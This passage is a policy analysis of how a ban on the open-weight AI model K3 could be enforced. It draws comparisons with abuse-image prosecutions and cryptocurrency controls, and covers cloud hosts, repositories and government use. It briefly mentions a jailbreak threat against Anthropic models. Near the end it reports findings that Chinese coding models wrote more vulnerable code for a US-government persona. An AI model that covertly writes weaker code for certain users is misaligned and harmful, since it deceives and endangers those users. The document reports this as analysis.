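British prosecutors have won convictions for making abuse images with AI, because the images themselves are illegal. Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Man who used AI to create child sexual abuse images convicted* reports that Hugh Nelson, who sold such images, pleaded guilty in August 2024 to charges that included making and distributing them. Investigators found him through his advertisements and payments rather than his software. They traced the payments to his home address, and an undercover officer contacted him through a forum he ran, according to Olliers' *Man sentenced for artificial intelligence enabled indecent image offences*.

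Police became aware of a second man in October 2024 through an image shared online, according to Sussex Police's *Heathfield man sentenced for creating child sex images using AI* (2025). A court gave him a suspended sentence in December 2025, and he was back in court three months later because police had caught him with more illegal content during that sentence, according to Burns's *Heathfield man avoids jail for possessing AI-generated child abuse images* (2026).

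Both men drew attention by dealing with other people. Someone who runs a model alone and shares nothing gives the police much less to find. A possession offence is more useful after the police have seized a computer for some other reason, because prosecutors can then charge the owner with possessing the generator without proving that he made a particular image with it.

The IWF's figures provide little evidence that existing penalties have stopped people from making these images. The factsheet reports that the IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385 per cent, which implies 13 the year before. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. However, the tools improved enormously over the same period, and nobody can tell how many more images people would have made if it were legal.

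### What a ban on possessing K3 would involve

A possession ban on a general model such as K3 would be harder to draft than section 72. Few people have a lawful reason to own an abuse-image generator, but people can use the same K3 weights to write a school's timetable or to attack its network. The law would have to ban either K3 by name or every model above some level of ability.

The factsheet describes how British border officers can scan a device in about 15 seconds for images already in a police database. A similar scan could look for K3's files by their digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes a file's fingerprint, and the compressed version changes nearly every weight. Naming the files would therefore not be enough, and investigators would have to analyse a suspicious file to show that it came from K3. Border scans would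 also miss everyone who downloaded the model without carrying it through an airport.

A ban could still deter some owners. Suppose 10,000 people keep K3 at home, the police catch 100 of them each year, and each of those caught goes to prison for five years. A private owner then faces a 1 per cent chance of prison each year, or an average of 18 days in prison for each year of possession. Longer sentences would not help much, because criminologists have generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A criminal group that uses K3 for hacking has even less reason to fear the ban, since serious hacking can already bring ten years or more in a British prison.

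A company takes a bigger risk by keeping a banned model. Any employee could report it, an auditor might notice the server, and the company could lose customers and government contracts if convicted. Most companies would probably delete K3 soon after a ban took effect, leaving it with people who are willing to break the law and hard to find. Governments that banned cryptocurrency had the same problem with private trading, and had more success giving orders to exchanges and banks.

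## Exchanges and banks: where cryptocurrency enforcement took hold

Most people who buy bitcoin pay with ordinary money and hope to convert the bitcoin back later. Both steps usually go through a bank and an exchange, which governments can license, fine or close. Orders to banks and exchanges have had much clearer effects than attempts to police private wallets, although many users found other ways to trade.

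### What an exchange does and what it must check

A new customer sends money from her bank account to an exchange, which credits her with a balance and matches her order with a seller's. The exchange records the trade only in its own ledger, as Dufouleur (2026) explains in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect*, a study for France's central bank. Nothing appears on the blockchain until she withdraws her coins to another exchange or a private wallet. Exchanges of this kind handled nearly $3 trillion of trades in December 2024, according to *Monero's Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (2025).

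Auer and Claessens (2018), in *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, argued that this dependence on regulated firms brings cryptocurrency within reach of national law. Customers could not easily switch to a foreign exchange because they might need a bank account in that country. This is less of an obstacle than it was in 2018, because traders can now send dollar stablecoins to an offshore exchange without using a bank.

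In most large economies, an exchange must register or get a licence. In the United States, it registers with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Know-your-customer rules require it to verify who its customers are, usually with an identity document. It must also check their names against sanctions lists and report suspicious transactions.

Exchanges must also tell each other who is sending and receiving a transfer between them. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended this rule to cryptocurrency from bank wire transfers. If Ana, a customer of a French exchange, sends bitcoin to Ben's account at a Japanese one, the French exchange sends the Japanese one a separate message with both customers' names and account details, because the blockchain has no field for names. The Japanese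 exchange can then check Ana against its own lists and hold the coins if it finds a problem.

If Ben keeps his coins in a private wallet, there is nobody to receive the message. For transfers above €1,000, EU rules require the exchange to check whether its own customer controls the wallet, but they do not bind Ben once he has the coins. Some coins are also harder to check than bitcoin. Monero, for example, hides payment details that Bitcoin's ledger makes public, and many exchanges stopped offering it under pressure from regulators. *Monero's Decentralized P2P Exchanges* describes how its users moved to platforms where people trade directly with each other.

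### Binance

Binance opened in 2017 and became the world's largest exchange while breaking most of these rules. For years anyone could open an account with only an email address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. In 2019 the company announced it would block American customers, but its staff then called the most valuable ones and encouraged them to submit information suggesting they were outside the United States.

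Binance's software matched buyers with sellers regardless of country, so Americans inevitably traded with people under US sanctions. American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* reports at least 1.1 million transactions involving customers in Iran, worth more than $898 million.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion profit it had made from American users. It also accepted an independent monitor for three years. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive. He served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

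Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, yet he flew to Seattle to enter his plea. Binance had no declared headquarters that American police could raid, but it had American customers and needed partners who dealt in dollars, so it had much to lose by refusing to cooperate.

Binance is still the largest exchange, and the case did not shrink it. Its identity checks began before the plea. Binance started asking all users for identification in August 2021, and from May 2022 it stopped those who had not supplied it from trading. Investigations already under way in several countries probably encouraged the change. A very large exchange that can identify its customers is more useful to the authorities than a closed one whose customers have scattered.

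### Garantex and its successor

Garantex, an exchange used mostly by Russians, had much less to lose in the United States. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022 for laundering money for illegal online markets and ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's computers and demand payment. In the 60 days before the sanctions, Garantex received 11.6 per cent of the money leaving known ransomware addresses, according to the analytics company Chainalysis, as reported in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*.

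After the sanctions, Garantex's average monthly inflow doubled, from $620.8 million in the preceding four months to $1.3 billion in the period to October 2022. Chainalysis attributed this to Russia not enforcing US sanctions, which left Russian users little reason to leave. Garantex also moved its working wallets to new addresses every day, which made it hard for American exchanges to recognise and block its payments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*.

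Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, another analytics company, told DL News that sanctions had succeeded against other exchanges, including Suex and Bitzlato (*Do Tornado Cash sanctions work?*). But in January 2023 French authorities took over Bitzlato's servers and American agents arrested its founder in Miami, so its case is weak evidence of what sanctions can do alone.

Governments took similar action against Garantex in March 2025. American agents seized three of its web addresses, German and Finnish police seized its servers, and the authorities froze more than $26 million. Garantex had processed at least $96 billion since April 2019, or about $44 million a day. The frozen money therefore equalled roughly 14 hours of average turnover. Indian police arrested its main technical administrator, Aleksej Besciokov, at the request of the United States. His lawyer told ICIJ that he died in a Delhi jail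 that August, before any trial (*Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils*, 2025).

Garantex's business moved to Grinex, a new exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan, where customers got their frozen balances back as A7A5, a rouble-backed stablecoin. The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025. Willkie's *United States designates Garantex for enabling cybercriminals* (2025) notes that the Treasury updated its case against Garantex at the same time, citing more than $100 million in transactions for ransomware actors and other cybercriminals.

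Grinex had operated for about a year when it suspended all operations on 16 April 2026, after somebody stole about $13.7 million from its users, as The Hacker News reported in *$13.74M Hack Shuts Down Sanctioned Grinex* (2026). Grinex blamed Western intelligence agencies. Chainalysis doubted this because the thieves had not moved the money as a state normally would, according to ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026). In a statement quoted by The Insider, Grinex also complained of sanctions and blocked wallets, so enforcement had evidently made business harder, though nobody has shown that it closed the exchange.

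Russians could still use other exchanges, including large foreign ones, but they now have fewer to choose from. According to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026), KuCoin stopped serving users in both countries in late October 2026 and was the third major platform to announce such restrictions that month.

### Freezing stablecoins

Stablecoin issuers gave the authorities another way to reach Garantex. Tether, which issues USDT, can blacklist any address, and the token's smart contract then rejects every transfer from that address. On the day of the seizure, Garantex suspended its services and said that Tether had blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion roubles (about $28 million).

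An issuer can freeze only the tokens that are still at the address when it acts. The people who robbed Grinex took stablecoins and quickly moved them through decentralised exchanges, which are smart contracts that swap one token for another without requiring identification. A thief can use these exchanges to swap stablecoins for ether or bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. The swap takes minutes, whereas investigators have to notice the theft and contact the issuer before a freeze can happen.

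Users can also switch to a token whose issuer will not cooperate, such as A7A5. American officials have far less influence over its issuer than over Tether, which holds much of its reserve in US government debt. But few people outside Russia's trading networks want A7A5, so a Russian importer who has to pay a supplier abroad will probably need to swap it for something more widely accepted, such as USDT, which Tether can freeze.

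### India's order to the banks

Binance and Garantex broke rules that other exchanges followed. India, Nigeria and China went beyond such rules and tried to cut their entire national cryptocurrency markets off from ordinary money.

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India gave banks three months to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrency, but it did not forbid people to own or trade cryptocurrency. The order forced many exchanges to close, according to Baker McKenzie (2020). Business Standard reported that others, including Unocoin and WazirX, quickly launched person-to-person services.

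In a person-to-person trade, the seller deposits her coins with the platform, which holds them while the buyer pays her by bank transfer. Once she confirms that the money has arrived, the platform releases the coins to the buyer. The platform handles no rupees, so it does not need a bank account. The buyer's bank sees only a payment from one person to another, which looks the same as a rent payment.

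The Reserve Bank acknowledged this trade in a letter to the exchanges, which Justice Ramasubramanian (2020) reproduced in *Internet and Mobile Association of India Versus Reserve Bank of India*. The Reserve Bank wrote that it had not prohibited cryptocurrency and had shielded the banks from its risks, but it also gave the growth of trading as a reason for the order. The order partly protected the banks, because they no longer had exchanges as customers. But they still carried money for cryptocurrency trades and could no longer tell which payments those were.

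In March 2020 India's Supreme Court struck down the order as disproportionate. Ramasubramanian, who wrote the judgment, noted that the Reserve Bank had not found in at least five years that the exchanges had harmed any bank. The Reserve Bank had also said repeatedly that cryptocurrency was not banned, and a government committee had called a ban an extreme tool.

Nobody has measured well how much trading the order stopped. The Reserve Bank told the exchanges that 5 million Indians had been trading 1 billion rupees (about $15 million) a day, but gave no comparable figure for the period after the order. Business Standard reported that trading was higher on the day after the order took effect than before it. That increase reflects panic selling and bargain hunting, and is little guide to trading over the following 20 months.

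### Nigeria's ban and the volumes nobody counted

In 2017, Nigeria's central bank told banks to stay away from cryptocurrency, but it largely failed to enforce the order, according to *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022). In February 2021, it told banks to find customers who traded cryptocurrency and close their accounts immediately.

Nigerians also turned to person-to-person platforms, and local reports soon described the ban as a failure. Trading on two of these platforms, Paxful and LocalBitcoins, rose by 27 per cent in the ban's first 85 days (Nairametrics, *Nigerians increasingly using Bitcoin since CBN's Crypto ban*). After a year the increase was 16 per cent and volume was $400 million (Adesina, 2022, *Nigeria's Bitcoin P2P trading surge by 16% since CBN enforced crypto ban*).

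The rising price of bitcoin inflated these increases. Its average price more than tripled between the year before the ban and the year after it, so a 16 per cent rise in dollar volume implies that the number of bitcoins traded on the two platforms fell by about two-thirds. Chainalysis's wider estimate has a similar problem. It says that Nigerians received $684 million of cryptocurrency in December 2020 and $2.4 billion in May 2021 (Cryptonewz, 2021), but bitcoin's price roughly doubled over those five months.

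However, Paxful and LocalBitcoins were only part of the market. In February 2024 the central bank's governor said that people the authorities could not properly identify had moved $26 billion through Binance in Nigeria in a year. That is 65 times the volume on the two platforms two years earlier. The governor was blaming Binance for the fall of Nigeria's currency, so he had a reason to choose a large number. But even if the true amount were a tenth of that, either the figures from 2021 and 2022 missed most of the trade or the trade grew very fast during the ban.

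Nigeria's central bank lifted the ban in December 2023 and let banks open accounts for licensed cryptocurrency firms. Two months later the government blocked the websites of several exchanges and detained two Binance executives who had come to the country for talks. Binance ended all trading in naira, the national currency, within weeks. Three years of orders to banks had pushed person-to-person traders onto Binance, a large foreign platform that the government could also pressure.

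### China's closures of 2017 and 2021

China's central bank first told banks and payment companies to stop dealing in bitcoin in December 2013. After a few uncertain months, the exchanges recovered and grew for another two years with little interference, according to *The Looming Threat of China* (2018). By December 2016, trades against the yuan made up 98 per cent of the bitcoin trading that exchanges reported worldwide.

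Chinese authorities closed the exchanges in September 2017. Early in 2018 they banned person-to-person trading and closed other loopholes. *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025) reports that the yuan's share of world trading fell from about 90 per cent to less than 10 per cent within days and approached zero by early 2018. Fulco reports a similar fall in China's share, from 90 per cent to 1 per cent, and calls the clampdown effective.

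Most of the collapse in the Chinese exchanges' reported trading volume happened before they closed, as fake trades disappeared. The exchanges had charged no fees, so traders could swap coins with themselves to make a market look busy. In January 2017 the central bank ordered the exchanges to follow financial regulations. They introduced fees, and reported volume immediately slumped. *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (2018) cites an estimate that the exchanges had overstated their volume by up to forty times.

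If the overstatement was that large in December 2016 and foreign figures were accurate, then of every 100 bitcoins reportedly traded, the 98 in China stood for about 2.5 real ones:

China's true share = 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 2) = about 55 per cent

Forty times is the top of the range, so the true share was probably higher. Even so, a fall from somewhat over half to nearly nothing is a very large effect, and no other trading ban has had one nearly as large.

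Part of that trade moved elsewhere. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* cites research showing that bitcoin trading rose by more than 25 per cent in Korean won and by 20 per cent in Japanese yen soon after the restrictions. Trading also grew on Chinese person-to-person platforms. The exchanges Huobi and OKCoin moved their business abroad, and some of their Chinese customers used VPNs to keep trading on them.

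On 24 September 2021, China's central bank and nine other bodies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, including foreign exchanges' services to people in China. Owning coins remained legal, as Blockworks' *No, China Didn't Ban Crypto. It's Just Pushing Exchanges Offshore* explained. A 2023 study by Griffith and Clancey-Shang, as summarised by Dufouleur, found that the 2021 ban lowered cryptocurrency prices and made trading thinner, and that both effects lasted and were stronger than in 2017. But these prices are worldwide, so they are weak evidence of how many people in China stopped trading.

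Many people in China apparently kept trading cryptocurrency after the ban. In August 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal figures, that users in China had traded $90 billion of cryptocurrency and related products on Binance in one month, more than users in any other country. China's ban removed the domestic exchanges and the easy link to a bank account, but it did much less to stop people who had a VPN and a trusted dealer who would accept yuan.

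### What prices show about bank bans

Much person-to-person trading leaves no usable record, so several researchers have studied prices instead. If bitcoin costs 5 per cent more in one country than in the United States, a trader can buy it in New York, sell it in the other country and transfer the money back. Enough of these trades close the price gap. A ban on bank services blocks the transfer, so the gap should persist.

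Dufouleur tested this using the dates of regulations in 28 countries and daily prices in 22 currencies from 2013 to the start of 2024. Partial bans, mostly aimed at banks, were associated with larger gaps between local and dollar prices, while rules on payments and securities were associated with smaller ones. The effects appeared only over the long run. Her data do not include China or Nigeria, and her main sample omits India, so the study supports the general mechanism but does not measure the effect of any of the three large bans.

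Other studies disagree about whether regulation moves trading at all:

- Auer and Claessens examined 151 news reports from 2015 to mid-2018. Unfavourable news went with a 3.1 per cent fall in bitcoin's price within 24 hours, and bans had the largest effect. General warnings from officials had none.
- Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, looked at 89 regulatory events and found almost no effect on local trading.
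- *Global Bitcoin Markets and Local Regulations* covers six markets with 99 per cent of world volume. Local rules moved prices only briefly but discouraged local trading for longer.
- Seikku and Sifat (2026), in *Bitcoin bans & regulatory segmentation in digitally native asset markets*, measured how price swings carried between markets in 19 countries. Bans partly separated China and Russia from the rest of the world, but some smaller markets became more closely connected after a ban.

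Some of this disagreement comes from differences in timescale. Feinstein and Werbach looked for changes around announcements and, like Dufouleur, found no short-run effect. A bank ban probably makes trading slower and more expensive over months or years, as exchanges close and dealers charge more for the risk, but it rarely causes a sudden exodus.

All of these measures miss people who trade outside exchanges or hide their location. A cash deal between friends appears in no exchange's records, and a Chinese customer using a VPN may be counted as Japanese. Researchers therefore tend to overstate how much trading a ban has stopped. Fake volume before the ban, as in China, adds to the overstatement.

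### Informal pressure on banks

A regulator can also discourage banks without issuing an order that anyone can challenge in court. In May 2021, more than a year after the Supreme Court's ruling, large Indian banks were still warning customers about cryptocurrency and citing the order the Court had struck down. The Reserve Bank told them to stop citing it, but did not tell them to resume services. According to a Reuters report cited in Forkast's *Indians find ways to continue trading crypto*, the Reserve Bank was informally urging banks to stay away from cryptocurrency.

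American cryptocurrency companies also complained about their regulators from early 2023, saying that banks were closing their accounts. That January, the three federal bank regulators had warned that holding cryptocurrency on a public blockchain was very likely to be unsafe for a bank, but they added that they did not discourage banks from serving any class of customer. In a later industry survey, 120 of 160 cryptocurrency hedge funds reported trouble with basic banking in the previous three years.

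The best documents come from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. In December 2024, after a freedom of information lawsuit backed by Coinbase, the largest American exchange, the FDIC released letters asking more than 20 banks to pause or not expand their cryptocurrency activities. It published many more documents in February 2025. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said the FDIC had resisted banks' requests almost every time, including through months of silence and repeated demands for more information. Hill had opposed the earlier policy, but the letters support much of his account.

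They are weaker evidence for the companies' main complaint. Most concern services that banks wanted to offer, such as letting their own customers buy bitcoin, and regulators told a bank to close a cryptocurrency company's account in only a few. Banks also had their own reasons to be nervous. The exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and Silvergate, a Californian bank that specialised in cryptocurrency clients, lost about $8 billion of those clients' deposits within three months and later shut down. Regulators clearly slowed banks' move into cryptocurrency, but it is still unknown how many of the account closures they caused.

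The policy ended in 2025. In March the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped requiring banks to consult them before starting permitted cryptocurrency activities, and the Federal Reserve followed in April. In August President Trump ordered regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as grounds for pressing it to drop lawful customers. Informal pressure needed no new law, so it was easy for regulators to apply and for a new administration to remove.

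### Why users had to come back

The controls on exchanges and banks worked because users still needed ordinary money. Rent, wages and taxes are paid in naira, rupees or dollars, so even committed bitcoin owners usually have to find someone to convert their coins. A ransomware gang can collect millions in bitcoin without anyone's permission, but it still has to find an exchange like Garantex before it can buy a flat.

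A few firms handled most of these conversions because traders prefer a busy exchange, where they can sell quickly at a good price. Most of these firms wanted American customers or dollars, so they complied when the United States threatened to cut them off. Garantex did not want either enough to comply, and sanctions against it achieved little until police in other countries seized its servers.

Enforcement at exchanges and banks had much less effect on people who could convert small sums through friends or dealers, and hardly any on those who never converted their cryptocurrency to ordinary money. The second group may grow. If a shopkeeper in Lagos accepts USDT and pays his supplier with it, neither they nor the customer needs an exchange, and Tether, which issues USDT, is the only company that authorities can still give orders to.

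Somebody who has downloaded K3 is already in that position, because a model's answers are useful without being converted into anything else. However, most businesses would rather rent a running copy than buy the server it needs, and the companies that rent it out have addresses, bank accounts and American customers.

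## Clouds, model repositories and business users

The closest equivalent to a cryptocurrency exchange for open-weight models is a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. An order to American hosts to stop offering K3 would cut off most of the American businesses that use it, but not anyone who has the files and a suitable server.

### How K3 reached American businesses

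Few customers are likely to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves because of the computing costs, according to analysts cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Developers like Moonshot therefore reach businesses mainly through the large cloud companies. Willison noted that most of the seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on release day charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

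Microsoft's customers had access to K3 within three days, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). They got it through Fireworks, an American hosting company that sells access to models on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI products. In November Microsoft (2026) announced K3.1 Pro under the same arrangement, in which Fireworks runs the model and Microsoft handles deployment and governance.

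Amazon was slower, although it had no general objection to Chinese models. In February its hosting service, Bedrock, added models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). But *AWS Deployment Reference* (ramiroez, 2026) found that on 12 August Bedrock's catalogue still had only the previous generation of these companies' models.

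One possible reason is K3's licence. Moonshot had asked only that very large commercial users of its K2 model display the model's name. K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. All their revenue counts, so Amazon would need an agreement to sell access to K3 however little it earned from it. Companies that run K3 internally or build it into a feature of some other product do not need an agreement, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, so an insurer can run K3 for its own staff without asking Moonshot.

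By late August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30 per cent of what they earned from K3. At Moonshot's own prices, that would be as much as $4.50 per million tokens of output. Reuters' sources said the companies had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see which data, or how Moonshot would check the clouds' token counts. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms.

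The talks with Amazon succeeded. On 21 September TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* reported that Bedrock had added K3 and that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect. Amazon was thus apparently sharing revenue with Moonshot two months after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked of sanctions. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported that Moonshot was still pursuing such deals with several other foreign clouds. Neither report gives Amazon's percentage.

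An American company that wanted K3 that autumn could get it in several ways:

| Way of using K3 | Whom a US order could reach |
|---|---|
| Hosted by Amazon on Bedrock | Amazon |
| Hosted by Fireworks, through Microsoft | Fireworks and Microsoft |
| On chips rented from an American cloud | The cloud, which cannot easily see what its customers run |
| On the company's own server | Only the company |
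| Hosted by Alibaba Cloud | Only the company, since Alibaba is in China |

### What an order to hosts would stop

The US government could forbid American companies to sell access to K3, or allow such sales only under certain conditions. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring any model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests before entering the US market. If later tests revealed a flaw, the government could withdraw the model.

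China already licenses AI in roughly this way. Every service open to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025 (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). A government can evidently supervise many hosted models. China's system is weaker evidence that it can supervise private use, because the rules apply to public services and mostly regulate the models' output.

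An order to hosts would affect small and large users very differently. K3 fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, a plausible American price, the server costs:

8 chips × $5 × 8,760 hours = $350,400 a year

A host charges an average of $6 per million tokens if a user sends three input tokens for every output token. The server therefore becomes cheaper than a host at about 58 billion tokens a year, or 160 million a day, not counting the cost of the engineers who maintain it.

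A small company that uses a million tokens a day pays a host about $2,190 a year. If hosts were ordered to drop K3, the company would have to spend 160 times as much to keep using it, and would almost certainly choose another model. A software company with 200 programmers, each using a million tokens a day, might save money by running K3 on a rented server instead. A criminal group with a few million dollars in ransom payments could also afford a server. Whether users kept access under the order would depend on their size and determination, which have little to do with how dangerous they are.

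Companies could also avoid an order by switching to a foreign host. In China, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's chip platform supported K3 as soon as Moonshot published the weights, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). An American company that switched from Bedrock to a Chinese host would start sending its data to China, which would be worse for security than leaving K3 on Amazon's servers. A sensible order would therefore have to cover the use of foreign hosts too, and the government would then be dealing with thousands of customers instead of a few dozen hosts.

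Hosting is also less likely than cryptocurrency trading to stay concentrated in a few companies. Traders go to a busy exchange because they need other traders, while an AI host's customers don't need each other. K3 gives the same answers on a small host's servers as on Amazon's. Large hosts run models more cheaply because they can process many customers' requests together, but OpenRouter lets customers switch hosts easily. If the government stopped the large American hosts, small ones abroad could take over much of the business.

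The order would hurt Moonshot more reliably than it would hurt K3's users. Large clouds pay Moonshot a share of their revenue, while people who run K3 privately pay it nothing. VOA Chinese (2026) reported that the talks with the clouds raised worries that American companies would give a firm under official scrutiny both worldwide distribution and an income. If the order is meant to cut off that income, hosts are the right companies to target.

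### The order of 12 June 2026

A month before K3, the US government showed how completely it could control a hosted model. On 12 June, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past the models' safeguards against hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the United States had never before applied export controls to a model itself.

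Anthropic could not tell quickly which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. A cryptocurrency exchange that had checked its customers' passports could have frozen only the foreign accounts. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. At leading American laboratories, up to 70 per cent of technical staff were born abroad, so such an order can lock a company's own engineers out of its best models.

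Commerce had reversed the decision by 1 July. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to a video caption in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). With a hosted model, unlike a downloaded one, the government can require a fix before it lets the service resume.

The order also gave foreign competitors a selling point. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers around the world to use open weights so that they would control their own fate. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the three launches as responses to the order, although only the marketing could have been prepared that quickly.

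Figures for a shift among users are harder to interpret. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* puts their share of businesses' traffic on OpenRouter at 45 or 46 per cent. Most of that growth must have come before June. OpenRouter also makes it easy to choose the cheapest model, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Nobody has shown how many customers left because of the order. Still, a foreign company now has good reason to keep an open model ready in case it loses access to its American one.

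### Clouds that rent out chips

Customers who rent chips from a cloud company decide what to run on them. Before K3 was on Bedrock, Amazon's customers could already rent a cluster of chips and install the model themselves. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* reproduces Amazon's instructions for doing so. An order to remove K3 from Bedrock would not affect customers who install it this way.

Amazon can refuse a model only where Amazon itself runs the software. One Bedrock feature lets customers bring their own weights for Amazon to run, but it accepts only certain model designs. In August, none of the newest large Chinese models had a supported design. On a rented server, Amazon sees little more than billing records and how much data goes in and out, so the same eight-chip server could be running K3, an American model or a drug-discovery program. A 1.56-terabyte download from Hugging Face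 would be a clue, but a customer who wanted to hide it could download the files elsewhere and upload encrypted copies.

The government could forbid cloud customers to run K3 and require cloud providers to put the ban in their contracts. Companies with lawyers would mostly obey. To check on everyone else, providers would have to inspect their customers' machines, and many businesses would refuse to put confidential data on a server that the provider searches.

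American rules on rented chips have so far dealt with who the customer is. Export law covers shipping a chip to China, but for years it did not clearly cover letting a Chinese company use a chip over the internet. On 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described this as a loophole that Moonshot was reportedly trying to use in Europe. The BIS rule on remote access took effect less than two weeks later.

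The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law by early November and, like other unfinished bills, will lapse on 3 January 2027. The BIS rule makes the Act less urgent, but a clear statute would still help if a cloud company argued in court that renting out a chip is not an export.

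For any of this to work, cloud providers would need to know who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later. President Trump then revoked the order behind the reporting requirement, but not his own January 2021 order on verifying identities. The new BIS rule gives large cloud providers some reason to check anyway, because a provider that doesn't know which customers are Chinese can't tell whether it has crossed the rule's threshold.

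Identity checks could make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model, but they would do little to stop people from using K3. An American company that rents one server to run it would pass every check, and so would a criminal who uses a respectable-looking shell company.

### Repositories, payment companies and app stores

A government could order Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to delete K3 and refuse new uploads of it. Developers would notice immediately, because many of their programs fetch models from Hugging Face automatically. The site could block exact copies more easily than modified versions uploaded under other names. An American order also would not apply to ModelScope, a Chinese repository run by Alibaba.

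Hugging Face could also keep hosting K3 but restrict who downloads it. It already lets developers require users to share contact details and accept terms before downloading a model. Compulsory identity checks would create a record of new downloads that could help investigators, but anyone who passed a check could then share the files with others.

Just Security suggests that a company which thinks a Chinese model infringes its rights should go to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can keep infringing goods out of the country. This probably wouldn't work for downloads, because in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about digital models of teeth, that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers only physical things. The commission might still be able to stop a hard drive containing K3 at the border.

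Payment companies have more influence over a repository that depends on small payments from the public. Civitai, the site for sharing image models, sold credits for generating images. In May 2025 its card processor stopped serving it, without any government order, because the site allowed AI-generated sexual images. The pressure led Civitai to ban models of real people the same month, but the site stayed open and later accepted cryptocurrency.

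The same pressure would affect K3 much less. Its files are free, and Amazon's business customers can pay by bank transfer. Payment companies could hurt a small host whose customers pay by card, but those customers could switch to another host the same day.

App stores are better placed to stop casual use. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores for nearly four weeks in early 2025, when a federal law exposed them to fines of up to $5,000 per user. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app that February over its handling of personal data, and allowed them again in April after the company made changes. During the suspension, people who already had the app could still use it, and DeepSeek's website stayed open.

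A similar order against Moonshot's Kimi app would deter people who just want a chatbot on their phone, but it would miss products built on Chinese models. Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. An Apple employee who reviewed such a product would see an American company's name and servers.

### Government purchases

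A government has the most control over what its own staff use. In early 2025, Texas, New York, Virginia and the national governments of Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices. These bans were mainly a response to the app, which sends what users type to servers in China. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers would avoid that risk.

It might still worry about the model's output. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the US government, found that Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when given the persona of a US government user. The firm said it had no proof that anyone had deliberately introduced the flaws, according to Open Source For You. A careful agency might reasonably avoid the models anyway, since it can buy others and a hidden flaw could do a lot of harm.

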